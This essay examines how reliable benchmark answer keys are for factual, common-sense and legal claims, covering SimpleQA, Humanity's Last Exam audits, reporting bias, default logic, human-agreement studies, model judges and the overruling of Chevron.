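Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tried to avoid such disagreements by allowing only questions with a single, indisputable answer. Their test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions written by people whom OpenAI calls AI trainers. A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct, and had to ask which city or which company instead. The answer also could not change over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season. For each question, at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had to be wrong.

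A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the second trainer considered the answer indisputable and stable. The trainers' sources also had to come from at least two websites. Even so, Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, or roughly 80%.

As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56:

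| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The automatic grader was mistaken | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its recorded answer was faulty | 28 |

The SimpleQA paper estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources conflicted. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Others had two correct answers, such as a question about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it was shown in both 2014 and 2015. The 3% does not include mistakes made by all three trainers who wrote or checked the answers.

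### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the test to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed had nothing to do with wrong answers:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Another question used the same source page | 1,231 |
| Another question was very similar | 431 |
| The source's publisher restricts how AI companies use its pages | 809 |
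| The set had too many questions of the same type or topic | 637 |
| The question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted | 145 |
| The question was too easy | 73 |

SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, probably because one trainer found an easy way to produce them.

The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions made up 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 3%. In most of the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Such questions are more likely than others to have wrong recorded answers, as was true of the hardest Wikidata questions. The researchers also removed numerical questions if any source differed from the recorded answer by more than 5%, which is a different test from OpenAI's.

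They corrected some of the remaining answers and source links, and matched the precision of each date to the question. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. The key gives 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, so a model that answered 8,333 failed under the old rules but passes under the new ones, which accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The ranges can be generous, though. A model asked for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 can be off by 100,000 and still pass.

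These changes affected scores even though the models stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0% to 58.4% when Haas and colleagues removed the 145 questions and added the ranges. It fell to 55.6% when they removed the 73 easy questions.

### What the selection leaves out

Selecting questions this way makes them much easier to grade, but it excludes questions that are disputed, have changing answers, or have several answers. It would rule out asking which country Loaita Cay belongs to, or where Roku has its headquarters without specifying a year. A good score on SimpleQA therefore does not show that a model can recognize a dispute or notice that its information is out of date.

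The grading rules can penalize a model for giving a complete answer. SimpleQA marks a response as incorrect if it adds a wrong name to the right one. If the key gives 2014 as the year of the Rolls-Royce's appearance, a model that answers "2014 and 2015" would probably be marked incorrect, although its answer is better than the recorded one. In SimpleQA Verified, a response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. This rule stops models from guessing several times, but it also denies them credit for reporting a real conflict between sources.

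### Search questions made from Wikipedia

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests of factuality from Google. One of them, FACTS Search, asks 1,884 questions of models that can search the web. People wrote only 328 of these, and software generated the rest:

| Subset | Questions | How the questions were made |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single search does not answer |
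| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software took questions from Wikipedia abstracts and replaced the subject's name with a description from Google's knowledge graph |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined information from several Wikipedia articles |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software linked several statements in Google's knowledge graph |

Each of the automatic methods can introduce errors. To illustrate the second method, Cheng and colleagues turn a question about John Lennon's birthplace into one about the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse". But Ono has married three times, so the new question has more than one possible answer.

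A Wiki Multi-Doc question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years. If each year had a 3% chance of being wrong, the sum would have about a 9% chance of being wrong. A KG Hops question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The answer is reliable only if the graph lists all the early films he wrote, so the key depends on the closed-world assumption.

Three people then used Google to check whether each question's answer was correct, whether another answer could also be correct, and whether the answer was likely to change within five years. A question stayed only if all three approved it. This should catch many problems like the one with Ono's spouse. It is less likely to catch Wikipedia's own mistakes, because someone who looks up an obscure boxer will often find his Wikipedia article or a site that copied it.

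The checkers also saw the proposed answer, whereas SimpleQA's second trainer had to find one independently. Someone who already has an answer may stop searching at the first page that confirms it. Cheng and colleagues then removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This step, too, tends to keep questions whose recorded answers are wrong.

FACTS Parametric, which tests models' recall of facts, depends on Wikipedia even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers, and annotators had to find a Wikipedia page that supported each one. They also had to search the wider web and mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it or the topic was disputed. This check can remove some of Wikipedia's errors, but a fact missing from Wikipedia cannot enter the answer key.

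### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 questions written by experts and intended as a difficult test for leading models. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Its agent Crow compared the recorded answers with published research, and independent experts reviewed questions.

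FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

The selection process probably contributed to this. The organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, which again favors questions with wrong recorded answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

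The audit does not prove that 29% of the answers are false, because published papers can be wrong too, and Crow can find a contradiction where none exists. In an earlier test of the software behind Crow, experts confirmed only 70% of the contradictions it found in biology papers.

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper in September 2025. When they checked a health-focused subset, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. The gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's seems to come partly from how many experts have to object.

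Either estimate is high enough to affect how a score should be interpreted. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 82% under the organizers' estimate and 71% under FutureHouse's.

About a month after announcing the exam, Scale AI, one of its organizers, offered to pay for reports of significant errors. Inviting corrections was not enough to find the faulty answers that the audit identified several months later. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

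### Labels that can be revised

*DeepFact* revises its answer key as part of the test. If a model's verdict on a claim differs from the recorded label, the model has to submit its evidence. An auditor, either a person or an AI agent, compares this evidence with the existing explanation for the label and changes the label if the new evidence is stronger. The researchers then score the model against the revised key.

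To test the method, researchers had PhD-level specialists label claims from research reports in their own fields. The test set included 143 hidden claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists labeled 60.8% of these correctly. After three rounds of auditing verdicts from increasingly strong AI agents, they labeled 90.9% correctly.

The first figure, 60.8%, probably understates the specialists' accuracy. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 claims, so someone who rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. The figure mainly shows that specialists often miss planted errors, and they may do better on a typical report.

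*DeepFact* also reports how specialists responded to an agent's verdicts on the hidden claims. The totals match the first round of auditing:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right at first | 44.8% stayed right | 13.3% stayed right, 2.8% became wrong |
| Specialist wrong at first | 22.4% became right, 5.6% stayed wrong | 11.2% stayed wrong |

The specialist accepted the agent's correction in 80% of cases where the agent was right and the specialist was wrong. The agent misled the specialist in 17% of cases where the reverse was true. Auditing therefore helped considerably, but it didn't correct any of the claims that both had got wrong.

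The researchers also tried changing a label only if a human and an AI auditor both approved. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% after the second round, but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third. The second difference is one claim out of 143, so the experiment does not show which rule is better.

Revising the key can also introduce bias. *DeepFact* warns that repeated updates may adapt the key to the reasoning style of the models that challenge it, and plans a new expert review once changes exceed 5% of the labels. The challenging model also has an advantage, because auditors review only the claims on which its verdict differs from the key's, and every change they accept adopts its verdict. Revisions can therefore only raise its score, and it still gets credit for any error it shares with the key. Auditing a random sample of the claims on which they agree would reduce this advantage.

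### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

The case for trusting a key that several people agree on is that there are many ways to be wrong but usually only one way to be right. Suppose two people each answer correctly with probability *p*, and that two people who are both wrong give the same wrong answer with probability *q*. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that an answer they agree on is wrong is

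(1 − *p*)²*q* / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²*q*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, this is about 0.1%. Wei and colleagues found faults in about 3% of the questions on which two trainers had agreed. The comparison is rough because some of these questions were ambiguous rather than wrongly answered. But it suggests that the trainers' mistakes were not independent, perhaps because both read the same unclear question and often the same Wikipedia article.

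Agreement among the people who check an answer is good evidence that it is true only if they could have reached different answers. Two researchers who find the same date, one in a parish register and the other in a newspaper, provide more support for it than ten who read the same encyclopedia article. Popular agreement can be even weaker evidence, because many people share false beliefs like those targeted by the questions in TruthfulQA.

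Training helps, but specialists can still make the same mistakes. They may have learned from the same textbook or missed the same recent paper, and a high rate of agreement would not reveal this. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a question has no answer, because one specialist may have read the decisive study while the other, who works in a neighboring field, has not.

### When a disagreement should change the key

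How seriously to take a model that disagrees with the key depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that 3% of the recorded answers are wrong and that the model never repeats one of these errors. If it answers a share *a* of the other questions correctly, the chance that a disagreement points to an error in the key is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97(1 − *a*)).

| Model's accuracy on the other questions | Chance that the key is wrong when they disagree |
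|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% |

The best model in the original SimpleQA paper answered 42.7% of questions correctly, so checking every answer that differed from the key would have been mostly wasted effort. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. Few of their answers differ from the key, and many of those that do could reflect errors in the key.

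*DeepFact* provides some evidence for this from two older fact-checking datasets. Its verification agent agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench. After the researchers examined the disagreements, they raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. More than 60% of the agent's apparent errors came from problems such as ambiguous claims or labels that did not match their evidence. These estimates have the same bias as the revisions, because the researchers did not look for errors that the agent shared with the labels.

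When a model's answer disagrees with the key, the evaluator should usually have the question reviewed. Reviewers should see both answers and their sources without knowing which answer is in the key. If one answer clearly has better support, the key should record it. If good sources support both, the evaluator can accept either answer or remove the question. A review is more urgent when several models give the same answer, but those models have trained on much of the same text and may share an error.

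After changing the key, the evaluator should give it a new version number and rescore every model, including those for which no one challenged the key. Scores from different versions of the key aren't comparable, just as scores from different snapshots of a knowledge base aren't.

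## Common-sense statements

Common-sense statements, such as that a dropped glass may break, are harder for the writers of an answer key to look up than the date Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, even if sources disagree on that date. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* reports that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who spent decades collecting common-sense knowledge, defined it as what the writers of an encyclopedia would expect readers to know already. One example is that an object can't be in two places at once. By this definition, Wikipedia's writers had good reason to leave out the common-sense claims that an evaluator might check against it.

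### Why text leaves out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use "reporting bias" to mean the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and also looked at Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext had extracted nearly a million instances of the claim that people may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that people may have spleens.

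| More frequent in web text | Less frequent in web text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "murdered" (2,843,529) | "hugged" (610,040) | 4.7 |
| "was late" (368,922) | "was on time" (23,997) | 15.4 |
| "won the race" (66,011) | "lost the race" (10,430) | 6.3 |
| Plane crashes (603,933) | Motorcycle crashes (269,158) | 2.2 |

In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes.

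Part of the explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but rarely a man with two legs or a yellow pencil. They also prefer to write about things that interest others, which explains why murders appear so often in text. Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem. When people judged 480 of Knext's claims, they rated those it had found at least twice higher than those it had found once, but further repetitions made little difference.

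Reporting bias can mislead an evaluator who searches the web for evidence. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" mentions the outcome because she expected the glass to break. Gordon and Van Durme recommend using such sentences to learn that dropped glasses often break. A verifier that only compares this claim with what a page states could instead count the sentence as evidence against it.

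When a knowledge base contains few of the true everyday statements, a missing entry is almost no evidence that a statement is false. Suppose a model makes 1,000 everyday statements, of which 900 are true, and the knowledge base contains 5% of the true ones and none of the false ones. It then supports 45 statements and lacks the other 955. Of those 955, 855 are true, or 89.5%, compared with 90% of all 1,000. The closed-world assumption would count all 855 as false.

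### Three collections of everyday knowledge

People rarely write down common-sense knowledge unprompted, so some researchers have asked them for it directly. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) list Cyc, ConceptNet and ATOMIC among the main common-sense resources.

| | How people built it | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Specialists wrote rules by hand in a logical language | Every tree is a plant |
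| ConceptNet | Volunteers typed in everyday sentences, and later versions added dictionaries and other databases | Shirt – at location – closet |
| ATOMIC | Paid online workers described the likely causes and effects of everyday events | If X pays Y a compliment, Y will likely return it |

Lenat began Cyc in 1984, and *A Reasoning Hardware Platform for Real-Time Common-Sense Inference* calls it the first real attempt to catalogue common-sense knowledge. Cyc's language can distinguish rules without exceptions from rules that usually hold, and it keeps statements in separate contexts. ConceptNet contains millions of assertions, and ATOMIC, from 2019, has about 877,000.

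The three examples differ in strength. The Cyc entry covers every tree, so a single tree that was not a plant would refute it. The ATOMIC entry only describes what is likely. The ConceptNet entry doesn't indicate how often shirts are in closets, so it can't be used to check a model's claim that people usually keep them in drawers. Knext's claims are weaker still because they all use "may". It learned 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so it supports either claim from a model.

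Building a knowledge base by hand does not remove reporting bias entirely. According to Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it listed from that period were. Every entry could have been correct, since the error came from treating the people listed as typical of everyone from that period.

### From ConceptNet to a multiple-choice test

In 2019, Alon Talmor and colleagues introduced CommonsenseQA, a test with questions based on ConceptNet entries. They selected a concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet linked to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, online workers wrote a question that the other two would not answer. For "bridge", a worker asked where on a river one can stand to see water falling without getting wet feet. Each question also had two more wrong options,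 one from ConceptNet and one from the worker.

ConceptNet therefore supplied most of the options but did not determine which one was right. Its entries link all three places to rivers but contain nothing about wet feet, so the label depends on the worker's own common sense, which nobody had recorded before.

The multiple-choice format hides some of this uncertainty, because the recorded answer only has to be better than four others. If an evaluator asked the same question without options, "on the bank" would be a good answer, but it would be wrong according to the answer key.

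Audits of similar tests have found many problems. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short description. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that a 2025 audit of HellaSwag by Chizhov and colleagues found ungrammatical options and misleading wrong answers. The survey also reports that models often chose the same ending when the auditors replaced the description with irrelevant text. A correct answer on such a question doesn't show that the model understood the situation. The auditors released a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. Ernest Davis's review of 139 common-sense benchmarks, also covered in the survey, found noisy labels and narrow coverage.

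Outsiders often can't tell how disputed the labels are. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) note that most such benchmarks do not provide separate labels from several people. Many papers don't even make clear whether more than one person labeled each question.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested nine AI benchmarks on people and criticized labels that nobody had validated this way. A later paper that cites their work reports that new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the original labels. In that worst case, a model that always agreed with the new annotators would score only 75%. However, annotators can contradict a label because they misread the question.

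Better instructions may prevent some of these disagreements. In *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022), annotators read the context and a short set of guidelines, then rated each option from 1 (bad fit) to 4 (very good fit). The correlation between annotators was above 0.9. The benchmark uses their average rating as the standard, so several options can be good answers to different degrees.

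### What "birds fly" asserts

Even if everyone accepts a statement, an evaluator still has to decide what it means. People accept "birds fly" although they know penguins don't, so it doesn't mean "all birds fly". It doesn't mean "most birds fly" either, although that is also true. Linguists call such sentences generics and have found that whether they are acceptable doesn't depend on whether they hold for most members of the group. People accept "birds lay eggs" even though males and chicks don't lay any, while "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong even if most books are.

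Consider a knowledge base with five entries:

- Birds fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins do not fly.
- Pip is a bird.
- Olga is a penguin.

If the evaluator reads the first entry as a universal rule, ∀*x* (bird(*x*) → flies(*x*)), the entries imply both that Olga flies, because she is a bird, and that she does not, because she is a penguin. Yet a reader would find nothing wrong with any of the entries. Without the entry about Olga, the rules would be consistent, but only because together they imply that there are no penguins.

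*RICA* (2020), a test for language models, writes common-sense axioms in first-order logic and turns them into implications with a premise and a conclusion. A universal implication holds in every case that fits its premise, so its premise has to rule out every exception. For "birds fly", nobody could list all the exceptions, which include penguins, ostriches, newly hatched chicks, birds with broken wings and birds stuck in oil.

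Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, makes the list unnecessary. In his notation, "birds fly" becomes the default

bird(*x*) : flies(*x*) / flies(*x*).

This means that if *x* is a bird, and assuming that *x* flies is consistent with everything else one accepts, one may conclude that *x* flies. The default applies to Pip but not to Olga, because the entries on penguins already imply that she can't fly, so there is no contradiction.

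This solution treats "penguins do not fly" as a strict rule. If it were a default too, either default could apply to Olga first and block the other. The base would then permit two sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions, and Olga would fly in only one of them. His original logic provides no general way to choose between them, so the evaluator would need another rule, for example that a default about penguins overrides one about birds.

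Suppose a model makes the four claims in this table. The evaluator counts only supported claims and judges each one by the entries that concern it directly:

| Claim | "Birds fly" as a universal rule | "Birds fly" as "most birds fly" | "Birds fly" as a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | Supported and contradicted | Supported | Supported |
| Not all birds fly | Supported and contradicted | Supported | Supported |
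| Pip flies | Supported | Unsettled | Supported |
| Olga does not fly | Supported and contradicted | Supported | Supported |
| **Factual precision** | **25% to 100%** | **75%** | **100%** |

Under the universal reading, the score depends on how the evaluator treats claims that the base both supports and contradicts. Under the majority reading, the model loses credit for the claim about Pip because a fact about most birds doesn't establish what one bird can do. The default reading comes closest to how people would judge the answer.

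However, defaults make the verdict on Pip depend on information that the base lacks. If an editor adds that Pip is a penguin, the claim changes from supported to contradicted. Under ordinary logic, a new entry can introduce a contradiction, but the old argument for a claim remains valid. The default reading therefore relies on something like the closed-world assumption for exceptions, which *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* also links to Reiter's logic. An evaluator who uses defaults should mark such verdicts as provisional and give more credit to "Pip can probably fly" than to "Pip can certainly fly".

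### How far people agree

A default describes what is normal, and people don't always agree on that. A 2024 study by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania measured how much people agree. Whiting and Watts gathered 4,407 claims from seven sources, including 581 from ConceptNet, 697 from ATOMIC, 709 aphorisms and 668 claims from political campaign emails. They recruited 2,046 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant said whether they agreed with each of 50 random claims and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each claim.

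If a share *p* of the participants agrees with a claim, the claim's consensus is *c* = 2|*p* − ½|. This is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Awareness, *a*, is the share of participants who correctly predict the majority's view. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of consensus and awareness, *m* = √(*ca*).

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 thought that most others would agree. Its consensus is therefore 0.73, its awareness is 0.95, and its commonsensicality is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus is 0.14.

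Plain factual claims about the physical world scored higher than opinions and claims about society. On average, facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. According to Penn Today, age, education and political leaning did not significantly influence how closely a person's views matched the majority's, but the ability to understand other people's thoughts correlated with it.

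Whiting and Watts also measured how large a group shares the same beliefs on many claims at once. According to Ruomeng Liu's 2024 slides on the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, only about 8% of people shared the same beliefs on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did on half of them.

The 8% figure could occur even if agreement on each claim were high. The analysis used 50 claims, so a quarter is 12 or 13. If 80% of people agreed on each of 12 claims and answered independently, only 0.8¹² ≈ 7% would agree on all 12. The researchers also chose the 50 claims to range from widely shared to contested. *Commonsensicality*, an article from Watts's research group, CSSLab, explains that a match covers both a person's own view and their prediction of other people's views, which makes agreement harder to reach.

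Most of the answers used to calculate the 8% were also predictions. The participants gave 102,300 ratings, or 1.1% of the 9,016,722 possible combinations of people and claims, and a statistical model predicted the rest. Liu notes that the model tended to overestimate agreement, so the true figure may be lower.

The study gives evaluators a reason to doubt that one benchmark author can speak for everyone across hundreds of questions, especially questions about social life. It doesn't show that people disagree about what happens to a dropped glass.

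### Scoring models against the spread of human judgments

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions. A model's consensus score is the share of claims on which its own answer matches the human majority's, and its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's answer. Its overall score is the geometric mean of the two.

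The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the participants. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024, did better than only about a third of participants. Most of the models are now old, although the study includes GPT-5.

This method treats the majority's answer as correct even when the majority is narrow. A model that rejects "Eighty percent of success is showing up" loses as much credit as one that rejects "Plants cannot survive without light". If 12 of 21 people agree, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 36% to 78%, so another group could easily have produced the opposite answer.

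The researchers' second method avoids this by treating the model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then calculated the commonsensicality of each claim in this population and compared it with the human value:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the human participants | 0.60 |
| Falcon-180B and the human participants | 0.43 |
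| GPT-4o and the human participants | 0.13 |

The 0.60 figure probably makes the models look closer to the best possible result than they are. Each half has only about 12 ratings per claim, so chance lowers the correlation between the halves. The models are compared with the average of all 23 or so ratings, which is more reliable. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.87 with that average.

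Still, a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks common sense. A person can be almost certain that accountants are good at mathematics without expecting 99% of people to agree. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no theory justifies treating the probability of "yes" as a share of people. They suggest later stages of training push many models toward probabilities near 0 or 1. Asking a model directly what percentage of people would agree might produce better results, but the study did not test this.

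Both methods measure agreement, so they can reward false beliefs. If most participants thought cracking knuckles caused arthritis, a model that correctly disagreed would lose consensus points, though it could still earn awareness points by predicting the majority's answer. An evaluator should check popular beliefs about bodies and objects against scientific evidence where it exists. The truth of claims about manners or what counts as a good excuse depends much more on what people accept.

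### A model as judge

Surveys are impractical when a model can produce thousands of new common-sense statements in an hour. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) use another language model to judge these statements. They argue that metrics such as FActScore don't work here, because the metrics need a trusted reference and people rarely document common sense.

Their experiment concerns natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman with a very big grin and the second says she has been shot. Connecting the two requires knowing that people with gunshot wounds typically show injury or distress. The researchers call such a rule an axiom. They had two models write axioms for 2,000 pairs from each of two datasets: SNLI, which uses short image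 captions, and ANLI, which has longer and harder texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each axiom from 1 to 10, and only a 9 or 10 counted as correct.

| Model that wrote the axioms | Correct on SNLI | Correct on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.0% | 37.5% |

Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that Llama produced more incorrect axioms than correct ones. But the judge rated how helpful each axiom was, using a prompt that included the right answer for the pair, so the ratings don't directly measure truth. In one pair, a woman helps a girl with an experiment, and the question is whether a mother is helping her child. A model wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child. This is true, but it led to the wrong answer, so the judge had reason to rate it low. A false axiom could also get a high rating if it pointed to the right answer.

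The same problem affects the paper's other main result. The researchers used an axiom only if its rating was high enough and otherwise kept the model's direct answer. This raised accuracy by 3.87 to 8.5 percentage points over direct answers alone. But the judge had seen the right answers, so its ratings could have revealed which axioms would lead to them. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are typically unavailable in practice and that people reviewed only a small subset of the ratings.

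A better prompt would ask whether the axiom is true and leave out the answer. Even then, the evaluator would be replacing a recorded knowledge base with the judge's own unrecorded one. Anyone can look up a ConceptNet entry and dispute it, but a judge's explanation is also generated text and may not show what produced the verdict. The judge's knowledge also comes largely from text, which has reporting bias, and it may share errors with the model it judges. If a company withdraws a commercial judge, nobody can repeat the test.

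*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with ones that conflicted with what the language models acting as judges had learned in training. Even strong judges frequently failed to follow the supplied reference. The study covers only question answering, but it suggests that a judge's own knowledge can affect verdicts that are supposed to be based on a recorded knowledge base.

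A model judge can assess statements that no collection contains, at little cost. The whole *Commonsense on Demand* study cost less than $150 in model fees. A current model is also very likely to be right that a dropped glass may break. Using a model judge is riskier for claims that people disagree about, because it may return a confident verdict that doesn't show the disagreement.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by having people rate a random sample of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge disagrees with a clear majority of raters on 8% of the sample, readers can estimate that it would disagree on about 8% of the rest. The evaluator should publish the ratings, the prompt and the exact version of the judge. The sample then becomes a small knowledge base that others can check and extend.

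### Whose common sense

The evaluator also has to decide whom to ask. Whiting and Watts's participants were English-speaking US residents, and Nguyen and colleagues emphasize that "humans" in their paper means this group. The weak influence of education or politics within this group doesn't show that people in other countries would give similar answers. Penn Today calls a cross-cultural comparison a logical next step.

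Some everyday rules vary by place. "Cars drive on the right" is true in the United States and false in Japan. Many Americans would accept "brides wear white", but brides in northern India traditionally wear red. If a knowledge base states the American custom as a universal rule, a model that describes a bride in Delhi wearing red will contradict it.

Default logic offers a partial solution. The knowledge base could keep "brides wear white" as a default and add a more specific rule for northern India, just as it has a separate rule for penguins. But this treats the American custom as normal and the Indian one as an exception, when an Indian evaluator could just as reasonably do the reverse. It also produces the wrong verdict wherever nobody has added the local rule.

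It would be better for the claim to name the population, as in "brides in the United States usually wear white". If a question doesn't specify a place, the evaluator can accept any answer that is normal somewhere or give more credit to a model that mentions the variation. The method of Nguyen and colleagues also works with other groups of participants, so an evaluator could score a model separately against people in Delhi and people in Chicago. Averaging the two groups would be a mistake for customs like these, because the result might not describe either group.

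## Legal statements

Legal rules vary from place to place, but legislatures and courts write them down, so an evaluator can check a legal claim against statutes and databases of court decisions. The need for such checks is growing. Since late 2022, courts have penalized lawyers and people representing themselves for citing decisions that do not exist or do not support their arguments. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court that lists 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them in 2026.

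### Four kinds of legal claim

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 decision, the US Supreme Court told federal courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administers. A model could make four kinds of claim about this decision:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Supreme Court decided *Chevron* in 1984 | Look it up |
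| Holding | In *Chevron*, the Court told judges to accept reasonable agency readings | Read the opinion |
| Status | The *Chevron* rule still binds federal courts | Read later decisions and statutes |
| Application | A judge must accept the fisheries agency's view that boat owners pay for onboard observers | Do all of the above, then apply the rule to the facts |

A case-law database is nearly enough to determine whether a decision exists. Databases omit some unpublished or very recent decisions, but if several large ones lack a supposed Supreme Court case, the model almost certainly invented it. The closed-world assumption, which treats any claim missing from the knowledge base as false, therefore works better for the existence of court decisions than for most facts about people.

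A holding is the ruling that decides a case and that later courts follow. A reader has to separate it from the parties' arguments, the lower court's view and the judges' side remarks. Sometimes no majority of the judges agrees on the reasoning, and lawyers then disagree about what the court held. Mistakes about holdings are hard to notice. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that a single unsupported statement, such as a legal standard attributed to the wrong case, can change a legal analysis and still sound plausible.

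Claims about what the law requires on given facts need the most interpretation. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model's output is "yes," with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but the answer is wrong because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

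Taranukhin and Shwartz judge a claim against an authority in a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. They call a claim warranted if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the status that the model gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, does not warrant a claim about binding law. They tried their labels on 18 answers they had written themselves, so their pilot shows how the labels work but not how often real models fail.

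### Deference to agencies before and after June 2024

Suppose a model claims that US courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In May 2024, this was a fair summary of *Chevron*, at least for federal courts. On June 28, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority.

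| Claim | May 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The Court decided *Chevron* in 1984 | Supported | Supported |
| In *Chevron*, the Court told judges to accept reasonable agency readings | Supported | Supported |
| Federal courts must accept reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes | Supported | Contradicted |
| *Chevron*'s ruling on the Clean Air Act is still a precedent | Supported | Supported |

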